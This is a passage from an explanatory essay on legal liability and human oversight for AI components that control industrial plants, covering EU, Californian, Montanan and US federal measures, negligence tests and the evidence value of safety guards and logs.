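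The number of questions also matters for practical reasons. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish 2^20 (1,048,576) outcomes. In theory, the machine could list them all and ask for one choice at the end, but no operator could read such a list.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. But such interaction also makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused the harm. They consider this trade-off between explaining a result and assigning responsibility unavoidable, but records can reduce it. If the planning program is repeatable, investigators can replay a session and change one answer at a time to see which ones changed the result.

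Their scheme also leaves out decisions people make before operation starts. It would classify both the driver in Tempe and an operator with a stop button at the guarded tank as trivial monitoring. But Uber relied on its driver to prevent a collision, whereas the tank's guard closes the valve even if the operator is asleep.

### Laws on human oversight

Lawmakers have tried several approaches, and few of them are fully in effect.

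| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted in 2024, high-risk duties postponed | People must be able to oversee high-risk AI |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software |
| California SB 833 | Held in committee in August 2026 | A person approves AI actions in advance, with an exception |
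| Montana Right to Compute Act | Enacted in 2025 | Infrastructure operators write a risk policy |
| US SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers pay for some unintended actions of their models |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, and Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation.

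A recital, which explains a law without creating duties of its own, comes close to describing a guard. It says that oversight measures should, where appropriate, include built-in constraints that the system can't override, and that the system should respond to its human operator. An AI component with a guard fits this best if someone also stays on the loop. A guard with a stop button may not be enough, because Chiodo and colleagues doubt that a person who can only stop the machine provides effective oversight.

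The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws, such as lifts. The infrastructure category covers safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A petrol depot probably falls outside it. The Act counts a part as a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property, so a water company might argue that its AI is not high-risk because the guard makes the AI's failures harmless. The strength of that argument would depend on the evidence that the guard works.

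California's SB 833 would have required a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve every plan or action before the system carried it out. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), the state Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0. The bill covered only state agencies that run or oversee critical infrastructure, so it would not have applied to a private refinery.

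An early version of the bill exempted only existing systems that an immediate pause would destabilise. CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) shows that the later, broader exception let an agency's own oversight staff replace prior approval with periodic reviews if approval would be "substantially disruptive" to the AI system. The bill didn't define that phrase or require a guard when the exception applied. A fast grid controller could therefore have had its human approver replaced by periodic reviews alone. A committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026.

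Montana's Right to Compute Act, by contrast, makes it hard for the state to restrict computing. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that the original bill required infrastructure operators to be able to disable the AI and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Legislators removed that clause. Under the final text, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), operators only have to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework. They write it "after deploying the system", when they may already have made the most important choices.

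### Laws on who pays

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer has to pay if an injured person shows that its product was defective and caused the harm, even if nobody was careless. The directive covers software, including AI, and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release when they decide whether it was defective. A manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm, so Matthias's lift maker couldn't avoid a valid injury claim just because the lift had changed its own settings.

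Victims of AI accidents may struggle to prove how a complicated model caused their injuries. Htin writes that a court must presume the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the directive also requires the victim to show that the link or the defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. A court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if it refuses.

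The directive protects only individuals, so the depot couldn't use it to recover lost sales. It is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, so if the AI component and guard were sound but the depot neglected its valve, a neighbour would have to sue the depot under national law.

In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in Transformer, an AI policy publication. If a language-model agent opened the wrong valve and injured a neighbour, the neighbour might be able to claim compensation from the company that built the model. The draft is about frontier AI, so it may not cover a small network trained to run one pump. Developer liability is also a poor fit for industrial plants because the model's developer usually can't inspect the valve or choose the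 guard's limits.

Sometimes nobody can tell which company caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Workers had inhaled fibres at several employers, and nobody could show whose had caused the disease. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the risk it had created. Within months, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one of the employers. For an AI accident, the Lords' rule would be fairer to companies that contributed little, while Parliament's would protect victims if one of the companies had gone bankrupt.

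### What a guard adds as evidence

A guard can make an accident much easier to explain, even if nobody understands the AI component. The table lists four ways the tank might overflow despite its guard, which is supposed to close the valve at 9.63 metres.

| What the records show | Likely cause | Whose decisions to examine |
|---|---|---|
| The guard acted at 9.63 metres, but the inflow took 20 seconds to stop instead of 15 | Worn valve | Maintenance staff and whoever set their schedule and budget |
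| The guard acted on time, but the level was rising twice as fast as the limit assumed | New pipeline, old limit | Whoever approved the pipeline change |
| The gauge read 9.0 metres throughout | Stuck gauge | The guard's designers and whoever accepted a single gauge |
| Someone moved the mark to 9.9 metres the day before | Unsafe limit | The person who changed it and whoever gave them access |

Investigators can't tell from any of these records why the AI component kept the pump at full speed. Often they don't need to know, because the guard was supposed to prevent an overfill whatever the AI did. But if a pump injures a fitter, the guard's log may show only that every check passed.

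The operator usually holds the logs and may have a reason to delete them. Copying each entry to an outside body as it is recorded would help protect against this. The logs should also include the commands the guard allowed, since a record of interventions alone would omit any that the guard wrongly let through.

Each limit also needs a named approver, who should see the assumptions behind the limit and the conditions nobody has tested, and should be senior enough to delay the start of operations. Such a person would meet the tracing condition. If the approver lacks that information or authority, investigators can use the signature only to identify whom to blame.

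Written limits and failure rates also help a court judge whether a company was careless. Htin uses a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a company is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose an overfill costs $10 million, and a separate gauge for the guard would cut the expected number of overfills from 0.051 a year to 0.001. The gauge would prevent an average loss of 0.05 × $10 million = $500,000 a year. If the gauge costs $20,000 a year, leaving it out is negligent. Htin warns that the formula breaks down when B is the effort of checking something people can't see, as with the hospital's diagnostic AI. The cost of a gauge is much easier to establish.

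### Compliance as a shield

A company with a certified guard could argue after an accident that it had done everything required. Htin supports a limited version of this defence. He proposes that courts presume a developer was negligent if its AI caused unexplained harm, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised standard. Companies would then know what was expected of them and have a reason to do it.

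Some laws already reward compliance. In Montana, an operator can satisfy the state's risk-policy rule with a plan prepared under federal requirements. Htin also cites a Texas law that protects developers who follow a recognised risk framework. That protection is limited, because only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the defence doesn't stop an injured person from suing under other laws.

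Elish's autopilot example shows how such a defence could go wrong. If the standard requires only that the guard close the valve at 9.63 metres, a guard that does so complies even if the limit was wrong, and the company can then blame whoever was on duty. The more narrowly the standard defines a working guard, the more accidents are attributed to human error.

Courts have long been wary of this defence. In 1928, two tugs without working radio receivers missed the weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm off the American east coast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 Hand's court still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Under the EU directive, complying with safety rules does not free a manufacturer from liability unless the law itself required the feature that made the product defective.

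A reasonable compromise would be to treat compliance as evidence of care that a victim can rebut, for example by showing that the limits left out a foreseeable hazard or that the company ignored a warning. A depot operator that had followed every standard would then still have to explain why nobody acted when the guard's interventions rose from two a month to eight.
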